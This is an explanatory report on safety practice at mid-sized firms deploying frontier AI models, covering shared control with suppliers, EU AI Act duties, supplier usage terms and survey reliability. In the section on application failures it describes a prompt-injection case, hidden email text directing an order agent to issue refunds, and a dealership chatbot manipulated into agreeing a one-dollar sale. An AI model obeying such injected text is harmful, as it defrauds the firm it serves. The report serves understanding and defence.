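# What mid-sized firms deploying frontier models do for safety

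## What does a mid-sized firm control when it deploys a frontier model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A few laboratories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make these models by training very large neural networks on text, code and images, then training them further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Most other companies, such as wholesalers and insurers, pay a supplier for access and use the model in their own offices or products. The supplier may be the laboratory itself or a cloud company that resells its models. At least two organisations therefore share control of the system. The supplier determines how the model behaves in general, while the deploying firm decides what job the model does, what instructions it receives, and which company data and systems it can access.

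### Which firms count as mid-sized

Mid-sized firms have no standard definition, and the definitions in use differ enough to change what a survey figure means. Under the European Commission's *SME definition*, a medium-sized enterprise has fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A firm that belongs to a larger group may have to count the group's staff and finances too. British government research uses similar staff bands. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, defines "medium" as 50 to 249 employees and "large" as anything above that.

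EU law is adding a category, the small mid-cap, for firms just above SME size. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026) contains a compromise text that member states' representatives confirmed on 26 June 2026. It defines a small mid-cap as a firm that has outgrown the SME limits, employs fewer than 1,000 people, and has either turnover of up to €200 million or a balance sheet of up to €172 million. The Commission had proposed a ceiling of 750 staff, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament announces agreement on simplified rules for small mid-cap companies* (2026). In June the text still awaited formal adoption, and it applies only to a particular package of laws, so it does not change the size classes that statisticians use.

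In the United States, the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026) defines a small business, for research purposes, as an independent business with fewer than 500 employees. Surveys of the American "middle market" mostly use revenue rather than headcount. The National Center for the Middle Market (2019), a business-school research centre in Ohio, sets the range at $10 million to $1 billion. Wells Fargo (2026), which helps to fund the Center's survey, gives the same range for the year-end 2025 edition. RSM (2026), an accounting and consulting firm with middle-market clients, expanded its range in February 2026 to $30 million to $10 billion. RSM counts 125,000 such firms with 50 million workers, an average of 400 each. That average includes some very large companies, though, and RSM's sub-bands are more useful than its total. In a cybersecurity survey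 of 501 American executives, RSM (2026) used "midsize" only for firms with revenue between $250 million and $1 billion.

Brennick Lighting is an imaginary firm that sells lamps and fittings from Ireland to shops and households in the EU and Britain. It has 400 staff, €90 million in annual revenue, an IT team of nine and nobody working full-time on AI. British statisticians would class it as large, the EU as a small mid-cap, and the SBA Office of Advocacy as a small business. Its revenue, roughly $100 million, falls within both American ranges for the middle market, but in the lowest of RSM's sub-bands.

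Brennick runs three AI systems. Staff use a subscription chat assistant to draft emails and summarise documents. A chatbot on the website answers customers' questions. The third is an agent, an AI system that takes actions through other software as well as producing text. It reads incoming order emails and can change delivery dates, cancel orders and issue refunds.

### One customer question, there and back

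Suppose a customer asks the chatbot whether she can still return a lamp she bought five weeks ago. Her question goes first to Brennick's server, where a program that Brennick's developers wrote (the application) puts together a request for the model. The request starts with Brennick's standing instructions, called the system prompt, which tell the model to answer only questions about Brennick's products and orders, stay polite, and promise no discounts. The application then adds the customer's question, the conversation so far, and any passages it has looked up in the company's files (a step called retrieval), in this case the returns policy.

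The application sends the whole package to the supplier's API, the interface through which a firm's software sends requests to a model run by someone else. A secret key in the request identifies Brennick's account. The model generates a reply on the supplier's machines, where filters may scan both the request and the reply. Microsoft, which sells access to models through its Azure cloud, describes a system of this kind for harmful instructions and outputs. The reply returns to Brennick's server, where the application can check it again, store a copy and display it. A guardrail is software that blocks or alters a model's inputs or outputs while the model runs, and either the supplier or the firm can operate one.

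Brennick's policy allows 30 days, so the model politely tells the customer no. If the lookup had fetched an old policy that allowed 60, the model would have said yes just as politely. In this basic arrangement, the model has no information about Brennick beyond what the request contained, and the supplier cannot know which policy is current.

With an agent, the exchange becomes a loop. The application sends the request with a list of tools and a description of each, such as one that looks up an order and one that issues a refund. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the model by default either calls a tool or answers directly at each turn, and the firm can use its system prompt to change when it does each. A tool call is only structured text, and Anthropic explains that the firm's application must execute it, except for certain tools, such as web search, that Anthropic runs itself.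 The result goes back to the model, which may call another tool, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer.

The model never accesses Brennick's order database directly. It sends a call to Brennick's code, which accesses the database. Brennick can therefore set a refund limit in the system prompt or in the code that pays out refunds. The model will usually follow an instruction in the prompt to refund no more than €50, but the same limit in the code holds whatever the model writes.

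### Four forms of deployment

How much of this a firm controls depends on what it has bought. Brennick's staff assistant is the simplest case. The supplier runs the model, the chat window and the filters, and Brennick decides who gets an account, which company files the assistant can search and what staff may paste into it. Microsoft's advice for this layer, which it calls AI usage, is largely ordinary IT security (access controls, data protection, monitoring) plus updated acceptable-use policies and staff training. Microsoft puts more weight than usual on users' behaviour because users have so much influence over what the system produces. Employees provide some human check because they read each answer before acting on it, but they may not read carefully.

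AI features inside bought software add a third party, the software vendor. If the vendor of Brennick's customer-records package adds a button that summarises an account, the vendor chooses the model, writes the instructions and decides which records to send. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that customers of such products do not see the model, its training or its grounding (the contextual data that the software feeds to the model). Brennick can switch the feature off, restrict it to certain staff or question the vendor. It cannot rewrite the instructions, and the vendor may change models without telling it.

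The website chatbot is an application built on an API, which gives Brennick more control. Brennick writes the system prompt, picks the documents and decides what to keep. ISACA's *The Shared Responsibility Model for Responsible AI*, guidance from a professional association for IT auditors, lists what a firm in this position has to add: content filtering, usage monitoring, audit logs and access controls. The supplier still controls training and the model's built-in refusals. It may also monitor traffic for customers who break its usage terms. That monitoring can catch someone using the chatbot to plan a fraud, but Brennick has to find wrong answers about returns itself, because they don't break those terms.

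An agent needs all of this plus tool permissions, because it may cancel an order by mistake before anyone has read its output, whereas a person decides whether to act on a chatbot's answer. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026) introduces a framework for dividing responsibility and argues that, as autonomy rises, responsibility should move from end users towards those who build the application and run the agent platform. In its example of a purchasing agent that negotiates with a company's suppliers, the developer is responsible for the limits on what the agent can agree to, and the company is responsible for the business rules behind those limits and for deciding when a person must step in. Brennick is both the developer and the company, so it is responsible for all of these.

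The usual division looks like this, though products and contracts vary.

| | Staff chat tool | Feature in bought software | Application on an API | Agent on an API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and built-in refusals | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier |
| Abuse monitoring | Supplier | Supplier, vendor | Supplier; firm for its own users | Supplier; firm for its own users |
| Instructions to the model | Mostly supplier; staff write the prompts | Vendor | Firm | Firm |
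| Data supplied | Staff, within the firm's rules | Vendor's design, firm's access settings | Firm | Firm |
| Tool permissions | Firm, through settings | Vendor, with some settings | Firm, if there are tools | Firm |
| Filters | Supplier | Vendor, supplier | Supplier's, plus any the firm adds | Supplier's, plus any the firm adds |
| Logs | Whatever the supplier makes available | Whatever the vendor makes available | Firm | Firm |
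| Human review | The employee who asked | The employee who asked | Only if the firm arranges it | Only if the firm arranges it |

Most firms are on the left of the table. Among the 598 British businesses in DSIT's survey that used AI for language and text in early 2025, 71% had bought ready-to-use software or systems, 14% had developed or adapted something in-house and 9% had paid an outside developer. The figures cover firms with five or more employees, so they describe small companies better than they describe Brennicks. The survey is a poor guide to agents because only 59 respondents used "agentic AI", and DSIT's glossary lists as examples autonomous vehicles and robotic process automation, an older kind of office software that need not involve a language model.

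Microsoft, which sells ready-made products, recommends the ready-made route, saying it minimises the responsibility and expertise a customer needs. The advice is still reasonable for a company with nine IT staff, but a firm that buys software loses much of its ability to see what the model received and why it answered as it did, which it will want to know when something goes wrong.

### Why a safe model can still fail in an application

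The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one failure does less damage. But a laboratory tests the model rather than the application that customers use.

Drawing on their work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring What Matters* that most safety benchmarks test the model without the parts a firm adds. One benchmark uses multiple-choice questions, which don't reflect how people talk to chatbots, and another omits system-level defences that its own designers call important. Yet the parts a firm adds can change the model's behaviour. The paper cites earlier experiments in which extra training on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards and adding retrieval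 made models less safe. Small changes to the system prompt, or merely to its length, had similar effects. At Brennick, a routine edit such as adding a paragraph about the spring sale to the system prompt could therefore make the model less safe.

Goh and colleagues' own trial supports the same conclusion. They tested two public-facing chatbots with 1,600 plain prompts and 33,600 harder ones, made by wrapping the plain prompts in known attack templates. The chatbots responded notably differently, which Goh and colleagues attribute to differences in configuration and context. The trial is weaker evidence than the earlier experiments because it covers only two chatbots at one government agency and does not isolate the effect of any single component.

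What counts as a failure also depends on the business, and better benchmarks would not change that. In one of the paper's examples, a maker of aerospace parts has little reason to worry about hate speech but good reason to worry about a wrong technical figure, while a companion chatbot raises the opposite concerns. If a refund chatbot receives a message about self-harm, a kind and sensible reply would pass a general safety filter, but the company may have decided that the bot should not handle such conversations at all. The Coalition for Secure AI describes a car dealership whose website chatbot was manipulated by customers into agreeing to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. A laboratory has no reason to train a model to refuse to sell cars, so the dealership needed to decide what its chatbot could commit to and had not done so.

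Prompt injection, in which text placed in a model's input makes it follow an outsider's instructions, complicates the division of control. Suppose Brennick's agent receives an order email with a line in white type on a white background telling it to refund the sender's last three orders. The application pastes the email into the request, below the system prompt. The model receives both as text, with no hard boundary between the firm's instructions and the sender's. If the model produces three refund calls and Brennick's code executes them, the sender gets the refunds.

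Only the supplier can train the model to resist such text, and the *International AI Safety Report* found that the success rate of these attacks declined over time. Brennick still has to decide for itself whether the program that reads strangers' emails should also be able to pay refunds without a person's approval.

The Coalition for Secure AI works through a similar case, in which an injected instruction gets past a chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data from a connected database. Under its framework, the model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses, and the platform provider for protecting the infrastructure. The application developer is responsible for guardrails, input checks and access to data, and the deploying organisation for the data policy that let the chatbot reach those records. The framework is a proposal from an industry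 group whose contributors include Anthropic, Meta and IBM, so suppliers helped decide how it divides responsibility. In a firm that builds its own chatbot, the same few people fill the last two roles. Goh and colleagues warn that testing by application developers may shift the burden of evaluation away from the laboratories, and they intend their tests to complement the laboratories' own.

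## What do laws and supplier contracts require of the firm?

A deploying firm's binding duties come from the law where it operates and sells, and from its contract with the model supplier. Brennick is an Irish company, so the main AI-specific law it faces is the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and is phasing in. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The amendment moved several deadlines and weakened the rule on staff training, so some of the compliance advice firms collected before that summer is now wrong.

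### Deployer or provider?

A firm's duties under the AI Act depend on its role. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text, which defines a deployer as any organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not anyone pays for it. Putting a system into service includes a firm's own use, so a firm can be the provider of a tool it never sells.

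A company can be both a provider and a deployer. When Brennick's staff use the supplier's chat assistant, the supplier is the provider and Brennick is the deployer. Brennick's developers built the website chatbot, and it answers customers under Brennick's name, so Brennick is both its provider and its deployer. Brennick would still hold both roles if it had paid an outside developer to write the code. The Act treats the model separately from the system built around it. The laboratory remains the model's provider and must document the model's capabilities and limits for firms that build on it.

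The order agent is harder to classify. Brennick built it for its own use, which suggests that Brennick is the provider, but the words "under its own name or trademark" don't clearly apply to an internal tool with no name. The cautious reading is that Brennick is the provider here too.

Under Article 25, a deployer can also become the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The Act classes uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, where errors can seriously harm people, as high-risk. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment and either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

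A company like Brennick is most likely to become a provider by changing a system's purpose, because this takes no programming. Suppose the HR department regularly pastes CVs into the staff assistant and asks for a ranking. Brennick would arguably have turned a general chat tool into a recruitment system, and would then owe a provider's duties, including technical documentation and a conformity assessment. The original provider must help by handing over documentation and describing known failures, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A supplier that includes this restriction in its terms can therefore leave the firm to do the work alone.

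A firm that gives an existing model extra training can become the provider of a new model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models suggest that this happens only when the extra training uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. A mid-sized firm adjusting a frontier model will use far less than that.

### Duties that already apply

Article 4, which has applied to providers and deployers since February 2025, concerns AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge people need to use AI systems sensibly and recognise their risks. Originally, firms had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of literacy among staff. They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the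 change was made because a stringent duty did not suit every kind of firm and particularly burdened smaller ones.

The measures must still take account of what staff already know, what the system is for and whom it affects. They must also cover outsiders who operate the system on the firm's behalf, such as a contracted call centre. A firm that does nothing is in breach. But a regulator would probably struggle to prove a breach by a firm that runs a one-hour course, and the article gives firms little reason to check whether the course worked.

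Article 5 bans certain practices for deployers as well as providers. An ordinary company could most easily break the ban on using AI to infer emotions at work, which has exceptions only for medical and safety reasons. Call-centre software that scores workers' stress from their voices would probably break it. The amendment added bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. A deployer breaks these bans only by using a system for that purpose, but a provider can also break them by leaving out reasonable safeguards when such output is foreseeable. A firm that offers customers an image generator under its own brand therefore has to check what the generator will produce.

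The transparency duties in Article 50 started on 2 August 2026. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's briefing, stresses that the delay to other parts of the Act left this date alone. The article divides its duties by role:

| Duty | Who owes it | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with an AI system | Provider | It is obvious from the context |
| Mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it | Provider | The system only assists with standard editing, or does not substantially alter what the user put in |
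| Tell people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Deployer | Uses that the law permits for detecting crime |
| Disclose deepfakes | Deployer | Lighter disclosure for evident art, satire or fiction |
| Disclose generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | A person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility |

Brennick owes the first duty for its chatbot because it is the chatbot's provider. A line saying "You are chatting with an AI assistant" would be enough, provided customers see it by the time the conversation starts. The agent needs a similar notice only if Brennick lets it reply to customers. If it only changes orders and an employee sends the confirmation, nobody outside the company is interacting with it.

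The marking duty is harder for Brennick to meet. As worded, it applies to any provider whose system generates text, including a retailer with a chatbot. But Brennick does not control how the model chooses words, so it would need the supplier to build in a watermark (a pattern in the output that software can recognise). The duty applies only as far as marking is technically feasible. The Commission has published guidelines alongside a voluntary code of practice. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Brennick's developers should therefore already have asked their supplier what marking it provides.

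### High-risk duties from December 2027

Article 26 contains the longest list of deployer duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed it. For stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment, education and credit, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The EU's legislators said they postponed the duties mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that will supervise and assess systems.

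None of Brennick's systems looks high-risk today. Drafting emails, explaining a returns policy and moving a delivery date are all outside the listed areas. That would change if the agent began deciding which private customers could pay in instalments, because assessing people's creditworthiness is on the list.

Suppose that in 2028 Brennick buys a newly released tool that ranks job applicants. The vendor is the provider and supplies instructions for use, which Article 26 requires Brennick to follow. If the instructions limit the tool to warehouse jobs, HR cannot use it to rank applicants for finance director. Brennick must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. A junior recruiter with no power to overrule the ranking would not qualify. If Brennick controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative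 for the tool's purpose.

Brennick must monitor the tool while it is in use. If Brennick has reason to think that the tool poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for such products). After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the vendor, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a ranking that discriminated against older applicants could count.

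Brennick must also keep any of the tool's automatically generated logs that it controls for at least six months. With bought software, the vendor may hold all the logs, and then this duty requires very little of the customer. Brennick must tell applicants that it is using the tool on them, and employers must separately inform workers before using high-risk AI on them. Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. These are mainly public bodies, private firms providing public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A mid-sized health insurer may therefore have to do an assessment that Brennick does not.

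Article 26 does not require a deployer to test the system before switching it on. The Act makes the provider responsible for testing, which makes sense for a finished product but means that a buyer can comply without checking how the tool performs on its own applicants. According to Orrick, the high-risk requirements will apply to a system that was on the EU market before the new date only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards.

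The amendment also extended some of the Act's concessions for SMEs to small mid-caps. It uses the Commission's narrower 2025 definition, which Orrick summarises as fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Brennick, with 400 staff and €90 million in revenue, qualifies. It would get simpler technical documentation and more proportionate quality management expectations, but only if it were a provider of high-risk systems. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) adds that small mid-caps would have priority in any EU-level sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out new systems. National authorities now have until August 2027 to set up their own sandboxes.

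A firm like Brennick benefits more from a lower cap on fines. A large company that breaches the deployer or transparency duties faces a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For SMEs, and now small mid-caps, the maximum is the lower of the two, so Brennick's is €2.7 million. The amendment does not exempt small mid-caps from Article 26 or Article 50. The promise of official help in Article 4 mentions SMEs specifically but not small mid-caps.

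### What the suppliers' terms add

Supplier contracts sometimes require more than the law does, and sooner. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to direct customers, companies that buy access to its Claude models through a cloud reseller, and end users of products that use Claude. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an analysis by ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November. Firms using Google's Gemini models through its developer API have two main documents to read, the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) and the *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024).

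| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | A qualified person reviews recommendations in eleven high-risk areas before anyone relies on them | No automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review | No automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in high-risk domains without human supervision |
| Disclosure | Chatbots and agents must tell outside users that they are AI; people must also know when AI produced high-risk advice or decisions about them | Ban on deceit and impersonation, but no general disclosure rule | Ban on deceptively passing off generated content as purely human work, but no general disclosure rule |
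| Agents | Firm is responsible for actions through tools, browsers and connected systems | Review rule covers transactions and submissions as well as decisions | Firm is solely responsible and may not automatically bypass requests for human confirmation |
| Training other models on outputs | Only with prior authorisation | Not for models meant to replace OpenAI's | Not for models that compete with Google's services |

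Anthropic's review rule is the most demanding. The reviewer needs enough training or experience to judge the output, a licence where the law requires one, and the authority to change the recommendation. The employment category includes screening applicants, setting shifts or pay, and evaluating performance. A company that ranks applicants with Claude must therefore have a qualified person review the output now, a year before Article 26 requires human oversight of the same task.

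The exclusions are broad, though. Anthropic exempts general information, internal drafting that is not itself the final recommendation, and carrying out a decision a person has already made. It also exempts applying a fixed rule where the model exercises no judgement about the individual. These exemptions cover most of what Brennick's staff assistant does. Some wholly favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim in full, can go ahead without review where the law allows, but a reduced payment cannot.

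The November 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibited automating high-stakes "decisions" in sensitive areas without human review. The current version says "actions", a change that matters for agents, and extends the rule to anything that seriously affects someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or "other consequential interests". It sets no monetary threshold. A €60 refund for a lamp is surely too small to count. Cancelling a self-employed electrician's €20,000 order is less clear, and Brennick would be wise to have a person approve cancellations of that size anyway.

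Google's API terms contain two conditions that a retailer could miss. The firm may not use the service in a website or application likely to attract users under 18, which could affect a shop that sells bedside lamps to families. It must also use the paid service if it offers its application to users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. These terms do not cover models bought through Google Cloud, so two companies using the same Gemini model may have agreed to different rules.

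None of these documents requires a firm to test its application before customers use it. Google comes closest by making the firm responsible for choosing suitable safety settings and factuality tools. But all three suppliers restrict red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults). Anthropic forbids customers to bypass its guardrails without prior authorisation, whether by jailbreaking (wording requests to defeat a model's refusals) or by prompt injection. It does permit security testing of systems the customer owns. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", which it does not define, but allows model evaluation and benchmarking. Google bans attempts to bypass its safety features.

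If Brennick's developers try to get their own chatbot to offer an unauthorised discount, they are testing Brennick's rules, and none of the suppliers is likely to object. If they use known attack templates to test whether the chatbot will explain how to make a weapon, they are also attacking the supplier's safeguards. Goh and colleagues used such templates in their trial of two chatbots, and this is a sensible test for a firm to try. But a firm reading these terms cautiously would ask for permission first, and one with nine IT staff may decide not to bother. The suppliers could easily fix this by stating that customers may attack their own applications.

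Suppliers enforce their terms by monitoring traffic and restricting access. Anthropic may warn a customer, slow its traffic, or suspend or terminate its access. OpenAI can also cut customers off, and lets them appeal. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a mix of automated detection and human review. For models sold through Google Cloud, the 2025 text of *Abuse monitoring* provides for suspension or termination if a customer does not deal with abuse. Under that text, Google logged prompts to monitor for abuse only for customers on its standard terms without an invoiced billing account, and those customers could request an exemption. A smaller company paying by card was therefore more likely to have its prompts logged than a large one paying by invoice.

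Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That figure covers every kind of account, so it doesn't show how often businesses lose access. A supplier monitoring its customers' traffic can also detect a request for malware far more easily than a missing human review. If Brennick rejected applicants based on Claude's ranking, the traffic would look much the same whether a manager had considered every applicant or nobody had.

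### Britain, Singapore and the United States

Brennick also sells to Britain, which has no equivalent of the AI Act. Regulators there apply existing law, so a firm can breach consumer law when its chatbot misstates a customer's right to return goods, just as it can when a shop assistant does. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the limits on significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, but people can still contest such a decision and ask for a person to intervene. The government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is closer to a checklist, with thirteen principles that include testing, monitoring a system's behaviour and keeping people responsible for it.

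Singapore also relies on guidance in addition to its data protection law. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agents. The framework advises firms to limit what an agent can reach before they deploy it, and to decide which actions need a person's approval. This is more directly useful to a company in Brennick's position than the AI Act, which has no separate rules for agents.

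American firms face different laws in different states. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 that would have required deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination, carry out impact assessments and notify the people affected. In 2025 legislators failed to agree on a rewrite and postponed the law to 30 June 2026. The 2024 text is therefore a poor guide to what a Colorado firm must do now, though summaries of it are still easy to find.

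California has several narrower rules. Since 2019 it has been illegal there to use an undisclosed bot to deceive someone into a purchase. From 1 January 2027, privacy regulations will require businesses to give notice, and in many cases an opt-out, when they use automated technology to make significant decisions about people with little or no human involvement. The state's privacy law applies to most mid-sized firms that do business there, because it covers companies with annual revenue above roughly $26 million.

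Texas's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires less of private firms. It mainly prohibits deploying AI with the intent to cause particular harms, such as unlawful discrimination or encouraging self-harm, so it largely doesn't cover a company whose chatbot causes harm through carelessness. The attorney general must give a firm 60 days to fix a violation before suing. A firm can also defend itself by showing that it found the problem through its own testing or substantially follows a recognised risk framework, such as one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

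NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary and groups its advice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. For Brennick's chatbot, that could mean naming someone responsible for it, writing down what it does and whom it could harm, measuring how often it gets the returns policy wrong, and fixing it or switching it off if the rate is too high. The framework leaves each firm to decide what error rate is acceptable. A supplement published in 2024 covers generative AI.

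ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), an international standard, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments, internal audits and procedures for correcting problems. Outside auditors can certify a company against it, unlike NIST's framework, so business customers may ask for the certificate. Certification does not establish compliance with the AI Act. It also does not show that a particular chatbot gives correct answers, because the auditor examines how the company manages its AI and does not have to test each system's output.

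## How reliable are the surveys of company practice?

Researchers learn what firms actually do mostly by asking them, and the answers vary a great deal. In surveys published in 2026, the share of organisations with an AI policy ranges from about a third to two thirds. Two British government surveys from 2025 differ by 16 percentage points on how many mid-sized firms use AI at all. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in who answered and how the question was worded.

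### The two official British surveys

DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) included questions on AI for the first time. The polling company Ipsos ran it for DSIT and the Home Office between August and December 2025 and interviewed 2,112 businesses, nearly all by telephone. These included 296 medium-sized firms (50 to 249 employees) and 155 large ones.

Ipsos drew the firms at random, within size bands, sectors and regions, from Market Location, a commercial database. According to DSIT's technical report, interviewers called each firm at least seven times unless they first got an interview, a refusal or evidence that the firm was ineligible. They asked for the most senior person responsible for cyber security. A firm with no interest in AI was therefore as likely to get a call as an enthusiastic one of the same size and sector.

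But only 7% of the randomly selected firms that Ipsos tried completed an interview, or 13% if unusable numbers and ineligible firms are excluded. The results are weighted to match the business population by size, sector and region, but weighting would not correct the bias if careful firms were more willing to talk about security. The published margin of error, 2.6 percentage points either way for a result near 50%, covers only random sampling error.

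DSIT's earlier survey of AI adoption used the same database, and 9% of the firms called took part. Interviews ran from February to May 2025, and 609 were with medium-sized firms. The survey left out the smallest firms, as well as education, health and public administration. Interviewers asked for the person responsible for technology, and DSIT acknowledges that this approach gives no insight into shadow AI, meaning staff use of AI tools that the employer has not approved.

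### Why one survey found 23% and the other 39%

The adoption survey found that 23% of medium-sized firms were using AI in the spring of 2025. The breaches survey put the figure at 39% that autumn. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, because a simple calculation that ignores weighting gives a margin of error of about three points for the first figure and six for the second.

Some of the gap is probably real growth, since the midpoints of the two surveys are between six and seven months apart. Adoption was also recent. Of the firms in the adoption survey that used AI for language, 60% had started within the past year and another 15% were still piloting it. However, only 5% of all firms in that survey said they were planning to adopt AI, so firms with no such plans in the spring would have to account for much of the growth.

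The surveys also worded their questions differently. The breaches survey had one broad question about AI tools, "at any level and for any task", and interviewers could mention ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot as examples. The adoption survey covered the technologies one at a time, using names such as "natural language processing". In follow-up interviews, DSIT found that even businesses already using AI were often unclear about which technology their tools relied on. A manager whose sales team drafts emails with Copilot would easily say yes to the breaches survey's question but might hesitate over those in the adoption survey.

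The surveys' different treatment of pilots, by contrast, probably narrowed the gap. The adoption survey counted a firm that was piloting AI as a user, while the breaches survey put it in a separate category, "in the process of adopting".

For businesses of all sizes, the two surveys differ by only five points (16% and 21%), although the second figure includes very small firms that the adoption survey left out. The broad question may make more difference in larger companies. In a firm of 150 people, somebody is probably using a chatbot, which counts as use "at any level". Among medium-sized firms that used AI, the adoption survey found that on average only 18% of staff used it, compared with 38% in firms of five to nine people.

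The published results don't show how much of the difference between the two figures reflects growth in adoption and how much reflects how the questions were worded. The 39% is the better estimate of the share of medium-sized British firms that were using AI in some form in late 2025, and it is already a year old. Joining the two figures with a line on a chart would probably exaggerate how fast adoption grew.

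### A quarter of firms have security practices for AI

The breaches survey then asked the 31% of businesses that were using, adopting or actively considering AI whether they had "specific cyber security practices or processes" to manage the risks of AI. Of those businesses, 24% said yes, 38% said no but that they might introduce some in the next 12 months, and 31% had no plans to. DSIT's main report describes the 38% as planning to act, but the answer on the questionnaire was "we may implement these", which is a much weaker commitment.

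This is the most useful official figure on how British firms manage AI risk, but about a fifth of the firms it covers were still considering AI and might have had nothing to secure yet. Firms that reported security practices make up about 7% of all businesses, while adopters make up 21%. So even if every firm that reported such practices had already adopted AI, at most about 35% of adopters reported having them.

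The report does not break down the 24% by company size. Micro businesses, with fewer than ten staff, make up 81% of British employers, so the figure mainly describes companies much smaller than Brennick. Medium-sized firms probably do better, because they generally take more precautions. For example, 62% of them had carried out a cyber security risk assessment in the past year, compared with 30% of all businesses. This evidence is indirect, though, because a firm can assess the risks to its network without considering its chatbot.

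The question also covers only security, which is one part of AI safety. A firm that had blocked chatbots on its office network could answer yes. If Brennick checked its chatbot's answers about returns every week but did nothing else, it could honestly answer no, because a wrong answer about returns is not a security problem.

### Surveys by companies and associations

The other surveys come from organisations that sell training, advice, audits or security products. ISACA (2026) polled more than 3,400 people around the world who work in IT audit, governance, security, privacy and emerging technology. ISACA sells credentials in AI audit, security and risk. It presents its results as percentages of organisations, but individuals answered the questions, so an organisation with several respondents could be counted several times.

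IANS, a security research and advisory company, and the recruitment firm Artico Search surveyed 113 chief information security officers. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) does not explain how the two firms chose them. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Every company in the survey also has a security chief, which a company with nine IT staff may not have.

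Two surveys concentrate on the American mid-market. Netrio (2026), which sells managed IT services, had the polling company Censuswide question 401 IT leaders at organisations with 200 to 5,000 employees. RSM, which sells consulting on cybersecurity and AI governance, surveyed middle-market executives in early 2026. The trade publication TechInformed reports that the Harris Poll carried out RSM's survey and also questioned more than 100 Canadians. The American firms came from across RSM's wide revenue range, so the results combine companies of very different sizes.

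Schellman's *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* (2026) covers 525 Americans involved in evaluating, deploying, securing or governing AI at companies with at least 500 employees and $100 million in revenue. The research company Researchscape surveyed them in April and May 2026 and did not weight the results. Schellman certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, so a firm that doubts it would pass an audit is a potential customer.

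IBM, which sells security products, publishes an annual report on the cost of data breaches. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) describes the latest study, carried out with the Ponemon Institute, a research organisation. The study covers 602 organisations that had all suffered a breach. According to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control*, the researchers conducted 3,558 interviews, or about six per organisation. That is an advantage over surveys that rely on one person at each organisation, who may not know what other departments do.

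If Brennick were American, its headcount would qualify it for Netrio's survey and its revenue would qualify it for RSM's. Schellman's survey would exclude it for having too few staff, and IBM's would include it only if it had suffered a breach.

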